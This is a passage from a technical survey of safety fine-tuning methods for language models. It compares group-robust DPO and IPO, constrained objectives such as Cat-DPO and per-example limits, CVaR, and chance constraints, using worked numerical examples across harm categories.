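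Wu and colleagues did not compare their loss with group DRO, and the two address different failures. Group DRO gives more weight to a category in which the model does badly overall. If a model refuses a plain weapons request but answers the same request as role-play, its average loss on weapons may be modest, but Wu and colleagues' variance term still penalizes the difference.

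## Worst-category versions of preference optimization

The worst-category objective also works with preference optimization, because it only needs a loss for each category. Ramesh and colleagues derived the preference version from DPO. They tested it on groups of people who disagree with each other, so some of their design choices fit harm categories poorly.

### From pairs to a worst-category loss

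DPO reduces each pair to a margin, $h_\theta = d(y^s) - d(y^h)$, where $d(y)$ is again the log of the ratio of answer $y$'s probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. The margin grows from zero as the safe answer gains probability relative to the harmful one. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$. Averaging it over the $n_k$ pairs in category $k$ gives the category's preference loss, and group-robust DPO minimizes the largest of these:

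$$L_k(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j \in k}\log\sigma(\beta h_j), \qquad \min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta_K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k L_k(\theta)$$

Ramesh and colleagues change one step in the derivation of DPO. They fit the reward to the preference pairs by minimizing the largest category loss instead of the average, and then substitute the same formula for the reward that DPO uses.

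The derivation also has a step in which a model maximizes the reward while staying near the reference model. Protecting the worst category in this step too changes nothing, because for a fixed reward, the best probabilities on one prompt don't depend on any other prompt. A single model can therefore be the best on every prompt at once, and so also on the worst category.

That argument assumes a model flexible enough to reach the best probabilities everywhere. With such a model, the worst-category loss would be pointless in the reward step too, since a model that fits every pair perfectly has no weak category to protect. The objective matters only because, in practice, categories share parameters, their gradients can conflict, and training stops early.

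### The alternating update

The algorithm handles one pair at a time:

1. Draw a pair at random from the whole data set, so that category $k$ comes up with probability $n_k/N$.
2. Compute the pair's loss $\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$ and multiply the category's weight $q_k$ by $\exp(\eta_q \tfrac{N}{n_k}\ell)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on $\tfrac{N}{n_k}\,q_k\,\ell$.

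The factor $N/n_k$ compensates for how rarely a small category is sampled. In the running example, it is 1.43 for fraud, 4 for self-harm and 20 for weapons. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. At that loss, with a weight step size of 0.01, a weapons pair raises the weapons weight by about 15% before rescaling, and a fraud pair raises the fraud weight by 1%, but fraud pairs are sampled 14 times as often. Other ways of sampling pairs make the jumps smaller.

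The text defines the loss in the published algorithm as $\log\sigma(\beta h)$, without the minus sign, which makes it negative. An implementation that followed this definition literally would remove weight from the categories with the highest loss in step 2 and make the harmful answers more likely in step 4. The error is only in the notation, since the convergence proof requires a non-negative loss and uses $-\log\sigma$.

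The gradient shows what the category weights add to ordinary DPO. Up to the constant $\beta$, a step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{N}{n_k}\,q_k\;\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^s \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^h \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the safe answer and lowers that of the harmful one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ is 0.5 at the start of training. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.05 when the margin reaches 3 and rises to about 0.95 when the margin is $-3$. Average-loss DPO therefore already gives more weight to pairs with low or negative margins, and the category weights add a second adjustment.

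All categories begin with the same loss, so their weights stay equal at first, even if the model initially answers 5% of harmful fraud requests and 60% of harmful weapons requests. Weight then shifts to whichever category's margins grow most slowly.

### The version with squared loss

Preference data usually record each pair once, with one winner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a winner that always wins has an infinitely higher reward, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows and training can push the model towards answering with certainty. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to avoid this. It replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance from a fixed target margin, and Ramesh and colleagues apply the worst-category maximum to it:

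$$\min_\theta \max_{q \in \Delta_K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\,\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j \in k}\Big(h_j - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. The loss on every pair starts at 25, falls to zero when the margin reaches 5, and rises back to 25 if the margin reaches 10.

If only the last layer of the network changes, the best parameters for given category weights have an exact formula:

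$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W \mathbf{1}$$

Each row of $S$ is the network's internal features for the safe answer minus those for the harmful one. $W$ is a diagonal matrix that gives each pair in category $k$ the weight $q_k/n_k$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is weighted least squares. Each round computes the category losses, updates the category weights and solves one regression, so updating the model itself requires no learning rate.

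The DPO and IPO losses have such different scales that a step size for the group weights tuned for one won't work for the other. In their experiment on survey answers, described below, Ramesh and colleagues used IPO with $\beta = 0.01$, which gives a target margin of 50 and a starting loss of 2,500 per pair. They set the step size to $5 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with 0.5 for group-robust DPO in their simulations.

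### What the convergence result covers

The proof requires the loss to be non-negative, convex, bounded and limited in how fast it can change, and the parameters to stay inside a bounded convex set. As in the group DRO theorem, the bound applies to the parameters averaged over all $T$ steps. The expected gap to the lowest achievable worst-category loss is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{10\,N}{n_{\min}}\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + K B_\ell^2 \log K}{T}}$$

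where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest category and the $B$ terms are the same limits on parameters, gradients and loss as in the bound for group DRO. In the running example $N/n_{\min}$ is 20. With only 25 weapons pairs instead of 50, the same bound would take roughly twice as many steps.

The DPO loss is convex when the score of an answer is a linear function of the parameters, as it is when training changes only the last layer. An equilibrium then also exists, meaning a model and a set of category weights where neither side of the game could do better by changing only its own choice. Safety fine-tuning normally changes all layers, as Ramesh and colleagues did in their one experiment with a language model, so the theorem doesn't cover typical safety fine-tuning or that experiment.

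Training on a limited number of pairs causes a separate error, because the best model for those pairs isn't the best model for all the requests they represent. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, bound this error for a method that extends group-robust DPO, again with a linear score. Their bound on the distance between the two models' parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound requires the smallest group to be 16 times as large. Adding fraud pairs doesn't tighten the bound while the weapons category still has only 50 pairs.

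### A simulation and an opinion survey

Ramesh and colleagues simulated two groups of people, each with its own reward function, using eight possible answers and 300 preference pairs. They compared the worst-group versions of DPO and IPO with the plain versions and with inverse-size weighting, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

In one scenario, one group had 20% of the pairs and the other had 80%, but both were equally hard to learn. Inverse-size weighting removed most of the problem, and group-robust training did only slightly better. In a repeat of this scenario with the answer features computed differently, the worst-group version of IPO matched inverse-size weighting exactly.

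In another scenario, the groups were the same size, but the easy group had pairs of answers that were far apart and the hard group had pairs that were close together. Inverse-size weighting has no effect when group sizes are equal, and group-robust training reached a lower worst-group loss than the plain methods. When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, group-robust training also clearly beat inverse-size weighting.

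Ramesh and colleagues ran their experiment with a real language model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 survey questions that records the share of people in each country who chose each option. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions each. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on the preferred answers, then compared plain IPO with group-robust IPO over five seeds. The group-robust version had a lower loss on the worst-performing country, ranked more of that country's answer pairs correctly, and left a smaller gap between the best- and worst-performing countries.

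The method put more weight on groups 2 and 5, which were the weakest before preference training. If the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most questions. Balancing by size would have cut Japan's weight from 28% to 20%. So the weakness came from difficulty, which favors an adaptive method. But the experiment did not include the inverse-size baseline used in the simulations, so the size of the advantage over simple balancing is unknown.

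Differences in training and small test sets also weaken the comparison. Group-robust IPO ran with twice the learning rate of plain IPO. It also lowered its learning rate when the worst group's validation loss stopped improving, whereas plain IPO used the average loss, so the group labels also affected the learning-rate schedule. With 10% of the data held out for testing, each country had about 31 to 71 test questions, and the choice of questions could account for a difference of a few points.

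Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main limitation is that it offers no significant advantage over standard preference optimization when groups are balanced and about equally difficult. They also offer a version with a parameter that mixes some of the average loss back in to protect average performance.

### Earlier methods with reward models

Preference training used group weights before DPO existed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes a reward model that Anthropic trained on one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. According to Ramesh and colleagues, the loss contained a parameter that set how much one of the two groups counted. This weight was fixed, like those a developer might choose by hand for fraud and weapons.

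*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) introduced a worst-group objective, also with reward models. It starts from an impossibility result: when people have diverse preferences, a single reward cannot represent them all. The method therefore learns several reward models $r_1, \dots, r_K$. It finds them by expectation-maximization, as *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes, a procedure that alternates between guessing which reward each comparison came from and refitting the rewards. It then trains the language model on the lowest of the expected rewards:

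$$\max_\pi \min_k \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the last term measures the distance from the reference model. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, with sentiment and conciseness as the two preferences, and on the larger Tulu2-7B.

Here the worst case does affect the step that trains the language model, because the rewards $r_k$ can disagree about the same prompt. One group may want a short answer and another a long one, so no answer is best for both. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst case makes no difference to this step in their setting, where every prompt has a single reward.

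Harm categories resemble the single-reward case because the developer has one policy for each request. A request for a phishing email, for example, falls under fraud, and there is no disagreement about it for several reward models to represent. Group-robust DPO also needs less compute because it trains no reward models, but it requires a group label for every preference pair, whereas *MaxMin-RLHF* infers the groups. *MPO* (2025) says that the max-min approach has notable practical limitations and proposes a post-processing method instead.

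### Replacing countries with harm categories

The survey experiment put the country's name in every prompt, in a sentence beginning "Opinion of people in". The name was necessary because the same question has different preferred answers in Nigeria and Japan. In the formulas, too, the reward depends on the prompt combined with the name of its group.

A deployed chatbot doesn't receive a category label with each prompt. If the training prompts contained the category name, the model could learn to refuse when it sees the name and do worse without it. Small models can depend heavily on the exact form of their training prompts. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on four simple questions. When they replaced the instruction template it was trained on with those of other chat models, the average probability it gave its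 own words fell from 0.66 to 0.35, and its answers drifted off topic. Replacing the whole template is a much bigger change than dropping one word, so this result only suggests what could happen.

The fix is to leave the category name out of the prompt and use the category label only to set each pair's weight. The formulas still work without the name, as long as the request alone determines which answer is right. A classifier could add the name in deployment, but its mistakes would then cause the model to make mistakes.

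The survey answers were also single letters, while safety answers can run to hundreds of tokens, and the margin is summed over tokens. Suppose training makes every token of the harmful answers 1% less likely and does not change the safe answers' probabilities. A 500-token fraud script then has a margin of 5.0, and a 50-token answer about weapons has a margin of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the losses are 0.01 and 0.47. The model has hardly changed on either, but the objective moves weight from fraud to weapons because the fraud loss is already near zero. The developer can check for this problem by comparing the lengths of the harmful answers across categories before training.

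The separate groups for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones need reversed preference pairs, with the helpful answer preferred and the refusal rejected.

### When the preference loss picks the wrong category

The bigger problem is the one already seen with a single pair, where the DPO loss was low although the model still preferred the harmful answer. A small invented case shows what this does to the ranking of whole categories. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to each request, a refusal and a harmful answer, and every request in a category behaves the same way. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss simplifies to

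$$L_k = \log\Big(1 + \frac{o_k^{\text{now}}}{o_k^{\text{ref}}}\Big), \qquad o_k = \frac{\text{probability of the harmful answer}}{\text{probability of the refusal}}$$

In the table below, the odds on weapons fall by a factor of 28, from 19 (95% against 5%) to 0.67 (40% against 60%), so the loss is $\log(1 + 0.035)$, or 0.03. The last column shows the category weights after ten updates with a step size of 1, starting from equal weights and holding the losses fixed.

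| Category | Unsafe response rate before | Unsafe response rate after | Preference loss after | Category weight after ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10% | 2% | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Self-harm | 50% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Weapons | 95% | 40% | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The loss ranks the categories in the opposite order to the unsafe response rate. Weapons has by far the highest unsafe response rate, but the objective cuts its weight by more than half because it has improved the most since the reference model. Balanced sampling would have kept its weight at one third, and does better here than the worst-category method.

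Switching to IPO would not help, since its margin is relative to the same reference model. One repair is to keep the DPO loss for training the model but update the category weights from measured behavior. Every few hundred steps, the developer would sample answers to development prompts and use each category's unsafe response rate in place of its loss. With the rates in the table and the same ten updates, weapons would end up with a weight of 0.93. The convergence theorem no longer holds, because the weights and the model are no longer optimized on the same objective, and the measured rates are noisy when there are few prompts per category.

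Extra weight alone may not be enough, because in the example the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ has already dropped to 0.03 for the weapons pairs, so each one barely moves the model. Starting a new round of DPO with the current model as the reference resets all the margins to zero and restores the factor to 0.5.

Real training produces the same kind of gap between loss and behavior. Razin and colleagues saw refusals fall by more than half while a preference loss improved. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times to stop their model and its predecessor from complying with harmful requests, and it failed each time. In one attempt, the training metric reached a perfect score while the model's own answers didn't change. One of the attempts took its preference pairs from an existing data set instead of the model's own answers. DPO can then learn to separate two texts that the model would never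 write, without changing the text it does write. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples finally worked.

A worst-category method pushes hardest on whichever group's loss is highest, so it also risks lowering that loss without improving the model's answers. In one set of simulations by Ramesh and colleagues, where the groups differed in difficulty, group-robust IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than plain IPO but chose worse answers for its worst group, judged by the true reward, which they attributed to overfitting. Group-robust DPO did not have this problem in the same simulations and had the lowest worst-group reward error of all the methods.

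### Later work, and the missing test

The closest successor is Jian and Yang's TPO, which protects against three kinds of change between training and use. For changes in the proportions of the groups, it uses the worst-group weights but limits how far they can move from the proportions in the data. For changes in the prompts within a group, it adds small worst-case disturbances to the model's internal representation of each prompt during training. For changes in people's preferences, it penalizes large margins.

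That limit makes the method less extreme than group-robust DPO. In the running example, suppose the weights may shift by at most 0.10 in total from the data shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The worst allowed case moves 0.10 from fraud to weapons and gives a weighted loss of 0.57, between the average loss of 0.49 and the worst-category loss of 1.20.

They also trained with each protection alone, so the group-only version is a direct test of worst-group weighting in DPO. The data were short texts labeled with emotions, and a clustering algorithm divided them into six groups by similarity. The table gives the percentage of preference pairs that the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ordered correctly in its worst group.

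| Training | Same as in training | Group shares changed | Prompts reworded | Preferences changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Group weights only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| Prompt disturbances only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| All three (TPO) | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

Group weighting made almost no difference. It raised worst-group accuracy from 77.1% to 77.5% averaged over the five tests, and from 83.8% to 84.1% on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. There was room for improvement. On the unchanged data, the Qwen model trained with DPO got 86.9% of pairs right on average, nine points more than in its worst group. Group weighting lowered average accuracy there by two points and did not raise worst-group accuracy.

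For the small Qwen model, the prompt disturbances account for most of the improvement, so variation within groups mattered more than the balance between them. The disturbances train the model to behave the same way when a prompt changes slightly, even where the group shares stay the same. In safety training, they would address reworded requests within a category, and the SORRY-Bench tests showed that rewording can matter a lot.

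These results are discouraging for group-robust DPO, but they don't settle whether it is useful for safety. An algorithm assigned the groups, which may have had little to do with what makes a pair hard. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the limit on the weights may have restricted the method too much. Ordering two given texts correctly also differs from refusing a harmful request.

No published study appears to have trained group-robust DPO with harm categories as the groups and then measured the unsafe response rate in each category. Cat-DPO comes closest, but it gives each harm category its own safety target instead of minimizing the worst category's preference loss.

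## Separate safety targets per category, and objectives that need no category labels

Some category is always the worst, so group DRO keeps adding weight to it even when every category is already safe enough for the product. Cat-DPO and related methods instead set a safety limit for each category. Once the model meets the limits, training can go back to making it more useful. Other methods ignore categories and focus on whichever prompts the model handles worst.

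### One limit and one multiplier per category

Safety limits in language-model training go back to Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives its objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

Here $r$ is a reward model's score for helpfulness, $c$ is a cost model's score for harmfulness, and $\tau$ is the limit. The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so a large, safe fraud category can hide a small, unsafe weapons category. The remedy is to set a limit $\varepsilon_k$ for each category. In supervised fine-tuning, the problem becomes

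$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{help}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_k(\theta) \le \varepsilon_k \;\text{ for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

where $L_{\text{help}}$ is the loss on ordinary helpful examples. The usual way to solve such a problem is to give each limit a non-negative multiplier $\lambda_k$. Training alternates between a gradient step on $L_{\text{help}} + \sum_k \lambda_k (L_k - \varepsilon_k)$ and an update of the multipliers:

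$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta_\lambda (L_k - \varepsilon_k)\big)$$

Suppose every limit in the running example is 0.50, all multipliers start at zero, and the step size is 1. After one update, the fraud multiplier is still 0, the self-harm multiplier is 0.10, and the weapons multiplier is 0.70. If the losses then drop to 0.30 for fraud, 0.35 for self-harm and 0.45 for weapons, all three are below the limit. The weapons multiplier shrinks by 0.05 per step and reaches zero after 14 steps, leaving only the helpfulness loss. Over the same 14 steps, group DRO would raise the weapons weight from 0.50 to 0.84, because weapons is still the worst category.

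A multiplier doesn't always end at zero. If the weapons loss rises back above 0.50 whenever the multiplier reaches zero, the multiplier settles near the value that keeps the loss at that limit.

Group DRO is a special case of this problem in which all $K$ categories share one limit $t$, and training minimizes $t$ subject to $L_k \le t$ for every category. For a given model, the smallest such $t$ is the worst-category loss. The combined objective is $t + \sum_k \lambda_k (L_k - t)$, and setting its derivative with respect to $t$ to zero gives $\sum_k \lambda_k = 1$. The category weights in group DRO are therefore the multipliers for the shared limit.

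Separate limits let a developer be stricter about weapons than about fraud. Limiting the loss on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can also keep over-refusal low. However, someone has to choose each limit. A loss of 0.50 has no obvious meaning for safety, and some categories are harder to predict than others, so limits on the unsafe response rate are easier to justify. To use them, the developer needs a way to measure that rate during training.

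In Safe RLHF, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, developers train a reward model and a cost model that measures harm, then run reinforcement learning with one adaptive multiplier. The constrained version of DPO in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) avoids the reinforcement learning and runs on a single 40 GB GPU, but it still needs preference models trained beforehand.

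### When the limits conflict

A developer can easily set limits that no model can meet. For example, the loss can never fall below 0.69 on the earlier set of near-identical requests with contradictory targets. If the limit were 0.50, this category's multiplier would grow by 0.19 at every step. It would reach 19 after 100 steps, and the category would dominate training. Group DRO also keeps raising the weight on such a category, but the weight cannot exceed one.

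*Every Sample Counts* fine-tunes with a limit on each example and penalizes relaxing it. The same idea works for categories. The limit becomes $\varepsilon_k + u_k$, and the training objective adds a penalty $\beta u_k^2$ for the extra allowance $u_k$, where $\beta$ is now the penalty weight and not the DPO constant. The best allowance for a given multiplier $\lambda_k$ is $u_k = \lambda_k/(2\beta)$, so the limits that are hardest to meet loosen the most. In the example, the multiplier stops growing when the allowance reaches 0.19, which corresponds to a multiplier of 3.8 when $\beta = 10$.

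A large multiplier is a warning that a limit is unrealistic, that two limits conflict, or that the labels in a category contradict each other. The developer should look at the data before relaxing the limit, because relaxing it lets the model stay unsafe in that category.

### Cat-DPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) had already simplified the single-limit problem to a form of DPO. As *BSO* describes the method, each answer is labeled safe or unsafe. When people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two, so that the safe answer is always the preferred one. It also adds the same fixed margin $\Delta$ to every pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, which makes the model separate the two further before the loss becomes small. *SafeDPO* reports nearly perfect safety, but a more conservative model.

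In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) treat safety as a separate constraint for each harm category and give each category its own margin. During training, a category's margin tightens while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and relaxes once its answers there are safe enough.

A simple rule with this behaviour makes the effect visible, though the formula in Cat-DPO may differ. Let the loss on a pair in category $k$ be $-\log\sigma(\beta h - \Delta_k)$, where $h$ is the DPO margin from before, and update $\Delta_k$ the way a multiplier is updated, using the unsafe response rate $u_k$ and a target of 5%:

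$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \Delta_k + \eta\,(u_k - 0.05)\big)$$

The table shows one update with $\eta = 10$ applied to the invented model from the previous section, for which the preference loss ranked the categories in the wrong order. The last two columns give the factor that multiplies each pair's gradient.

| Category | Unsafe response rate | New safety margin | Gradient factor before | Gradient factor after |
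|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Self-harm | 10% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Weapons | 40% | 3.5 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

Ordinary DPO had almost stopped training on the weapons category. Adding the safety margin makes the model train on it again, because the margin depends on how the model behaves now rather than on how much it has improved over the reference model. This works only if the unsafe response rate is measured on the model's own answers, with enough prompts per category to be reliable.

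Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six preference-learning baselines on two language models. They report that it improved overall helpfulness and harmlessness and reduced both the variance in safety across categories and the gap between the best and worst categories. Their tests appear to include XSTest and data from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labeled for 19 harm categories and three severity levels.

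These claims are the most relevant in the literature to whether training by harm category works, and they favour it. However, the abstract doesn't give the sizes of the improvements, and a smaller gap between categories doesn't by itself mean a safer worst category. For example, if unsafe response rates in three categories went from 2%, 10% and 20% to 15%, 18% and 21%, the gap would shrink from 18 points to 6, but the worst category would be slightly less safe. For comparison, *aiXamine* (2026) found an average gap of 16.8 points between a model's best and worst categories in its safety alignment tests.

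The abstract contrasts Cat-DPO with methods that apply one safety signal to every pair. Beating those methods would show that category information helps, but not that an adaptive margin works better than balanced sampling or a few fixed margins set by hand.

### The worst prompts, whatever their category

Labels for harm categories cost money and can be wrong, and a weakness may not follow category lines. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) needs no labels. At level $\alpha$, it is the mean loss over the worst $\alpha$ share of examples. The standard formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced for financial risk, is

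$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t\left\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\; \ell_i - t)\right\}$$

The best $t$ is the loss that separates the worst share from the rest. If every loss in the running example equaled its category's mean, the worst 5% would be the 50 weapons examples, and the CVaR would be 1.20, the same as the worst-category loss. The worst 10% would also include 50 self-harm examples, which would lower the CVaR to 0.90. At 100%, the CVaR is the average loss, 0.49.

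Real losses vary within categories. Suppose 70 of the fraud examples have a loss of 2.20 and the other 630 have 0.20. The fraud mean is still 0.40, but the worst 5% are now all fraud examples, and CVaR gives weapons no weight. This weighting is right if those 70 requests reveal a real weakness in the model. If their losses are high only because they are long, oddly worded or mislabeled, training concentrates on the wrong data.

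CVaR protects categories that nobody has defined. It is the highest mean loss over any subset that contains an $\alpha$ share of the data, so at $\alpha = 5\%$ it is an upper bound on the mean loss of every category with at least 5% of the examples. For ten requests about explosives that make up 1% of the data, the bound is five times as high.

Estimating the tail from small batches is hard, since the worst 5% of 32 examples is fewer than two. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, show that most such estimates are biased and that longer training doesn't remove the bias. The formula above avoids this bias for CVaR, because for a fixed $t$ it is an ordinary average. For other risk measures, Horwitz and colleagues subtract a running estimate of the bias. In a simulated game with 15 samples per step, this reduced the remaining squared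 error from about $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

Horwitz and colleagues train a model against a copy of itself, using a preference model to estimate how likely each answer is to win. Earlier versions of this method maximize the average chance of winning, so a model that gives consistently decent answers can score the same as one that usually wins but occasionally produces something terrible. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with CVaR or with entropic risk, a smoother measure that weights outcomes exponentially, much as group DRO weights categories.

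The effect of a risk measure depends heavily on whether it is applied to the prompts, the sampled answers, groups such as annotators or types of harm, or the opponent's answers. Applying it to prompts changes the path of training but not the best answer to each prompt, much as Ramesh and colleagues found for worst-group objectives. Horwitz and colleagues apply the risk measure to the opponent's answers, so their results provide little evidence about CVaR over prompts.

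The study found no statistically significant drop in how often people would prefer the model's answers, while safety win rates rose consistently, including on held-out types of harm. But a win rate only measures a model relative to another model, so a model can win nine comparisons in ten in every harm category and still give much worse answers in one category when it loses. A report on tail robustness should therefore give the unsafe response rate and the severity of the worst answers for each category, alongside the win rates.

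### A limit on the share of failures

A chance constraint limits how many examples may fail. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use one to protect a safety-trained model during later fine-tuning on other data. For each safety example, they take the increase in loss since the reference model, $\Delta\ell_i$, and require

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

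so that at most an $\alpha$ share of the examples gets worse by more than $\tau$. Comparing each example with its own earlier loss removes differences in how hard the examples are to predict.

If fine-tuning raised the loss on the 50 weapons examples by 2.0 and changed nothing else, the average over 1,000 examples would rise by only 0.10, which a limit on the average might allow. A chance constraint that lets at most 2% of examples breach their limit would rule this out. With a tolerance of 5%, the model could lose every weapons refusal and still satisfy the constraint, because weapons examples are exactly 5% of the data. The constraint also treats small and large breaches equally. *Every Sample Counts* raises the same objection.

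Gradient descent can't optimize a count directly, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with the larger quantity $\max(0,\, 1 + \beta(\Delta\ell_i - \tau))$. With their settings of $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this simplifies to ten times the increase in loss, with improvements counted as zero. The average increase must then be at most 0.005. This condition is much stricter than the original limit on the count, and it also guarantees that the CVaR of the increases at the 5% level is at most 0.1. In the example above, the weapons examples could get worse by only 0.1 each.

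Let $g$ be the average of these quantities minus $\alpha$, so that the constraint holds when $g \le 0$. At each step the algorithm checks whether the normal fine-tuning step would raise $g$ too fast. If not, it takes the normal step. Otherwise it corrects the step as little as possible, by subtracting $\lambda^\star \nabla g$ with

$$\lambda^\star = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa\, g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right)$$

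where $L$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\kappa$ sets how close to the limit the model may go before the correction starts. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, $\lambda^\star$ has no memory, so it drops to zero as soon as the correction is unnecessary. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

Entesari and Fazlyab trained three models on 5,000 safe examples, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows the results for school mathematics, the hardest of the three tasks. A moderation model classified the answers to 700 harmful prompts. Each cell gives the percentage it classed as harmful, followed by the accuracy on the task. SafeLoRA is an existing defence that edits the parameter changes after fine-tuning.

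| Model | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 / 28.0 | 43.4 / 38.0 | 55.3 / 18.5 |
| After safety training | 35.0 / 17.0 | 54.6 / 25.0 | 78.6 / 17.5 |
| Then plain fine-tuning | 63.7 / 63.3 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 89.4 / 35.5 |
| Then SafeLoRA | 35.8 / 13.5 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 77.8 / 17.3 |
| Then chance constraint | 36.0 / 26.7 | 54.8 / 32.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

With the constraint, harm stayed at about the level of the safety-trained model, and task accuracy rose. On the smaller Qwen model and a simpler task, the share of harmful outputs rose only from 31.1% to 34.0% as the harmful part of the fine-tuning data grew from 5% to 50%. With plain fine-tuning, it rose from 42.5% to 54.6%.

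Safety training had made two of the three models more harmful, and a constraint relative to a reference model can only preserve the safety that model already has. The paper's claim to outperform the other defences consistently is also too strong. The method is meant to reduce harm in the worst answers, yet SafeLoRA had a lower 90th percentile of harm in all six comparisons on the Qwen models. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that defences with lower harm than theirs achieve it by failing to learn the task. That fits the mathematics results, but on the two classification tasks SafeLoRA's accuracy was similar to theirs. None of these scores is broken down by harm category, so they would not show a failure concentrated in one category.

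### A limit on every example

The strictest option requires $\ell_i \le \varepsilon$ for every example, which gives each example its own multiplier. *Every Sample Counts* compares this with two simpler methods: a limit on the average loss, which has one multiplier for all the data, and a penalty that the developer fixes in advance. A limit for each category would fall between the per-example and average limits, with one multiplier per category.

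Ordinary multipliers can fail to find the right solution when the loss is not convex. The method therefore adds a quadratic penalty, and the weight on example $i$ becomes

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + 2\alpha(\ell_i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is now a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty. An example that breaks its limit gets weight at once, before its multiplier has had time to grow. An example that meets its limit comfortably gets none.

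The safety experiment started from a 7B Llama model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, which was helpful but unsafe. Training kept the model close to this starting model on ordinary instructions, while requiring the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold for each harmful prompt and below another for each ordinary one. The table gives the distance from the starting model on held-out instructions (lower is better) and the percentage of answers on a separate safety test that a cost model rated harmless.

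| Method | Distance from helpful model | Rated harmless |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO, margin 5 | 1.4 | 45% (±20) |
| SafeDPO, margin 10 | 1.0 | 47% (±30) |
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% (±9) |
| Average limit, two settings | 0.37 and 5 | 53% (±10) and 78% (±30) |
| Limit per example | 0.2 | 96% (±2) |
| Limit per example, relaxed ($\beta = 20$) | 0.12 | 77% (±2) |
| Limit per example, relaxed ($\beta = 10$) | 0.087 | 60% (±1) |

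The per-example limits produced the safest model and kept it closer to the helpful one than any method that did not use them. The model refused all held-out harmful prompts, and its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell by 5%, compared with 9% for other methods at the same refusal rate. Relaxing the limits preserved more of the original behaviour but lost much of the safety. SafeDPO was far less safe here than in its developers' own tests, where they report near-perfect safety, so the set-up or tuning of that baseline probably matters a lot.

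Per-example limits improved the worst examples most. On the worst 5% of safety examples, the average loss was 0.09 with per-example limits, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty shifted most examples but left the largest violations almost unchanged.

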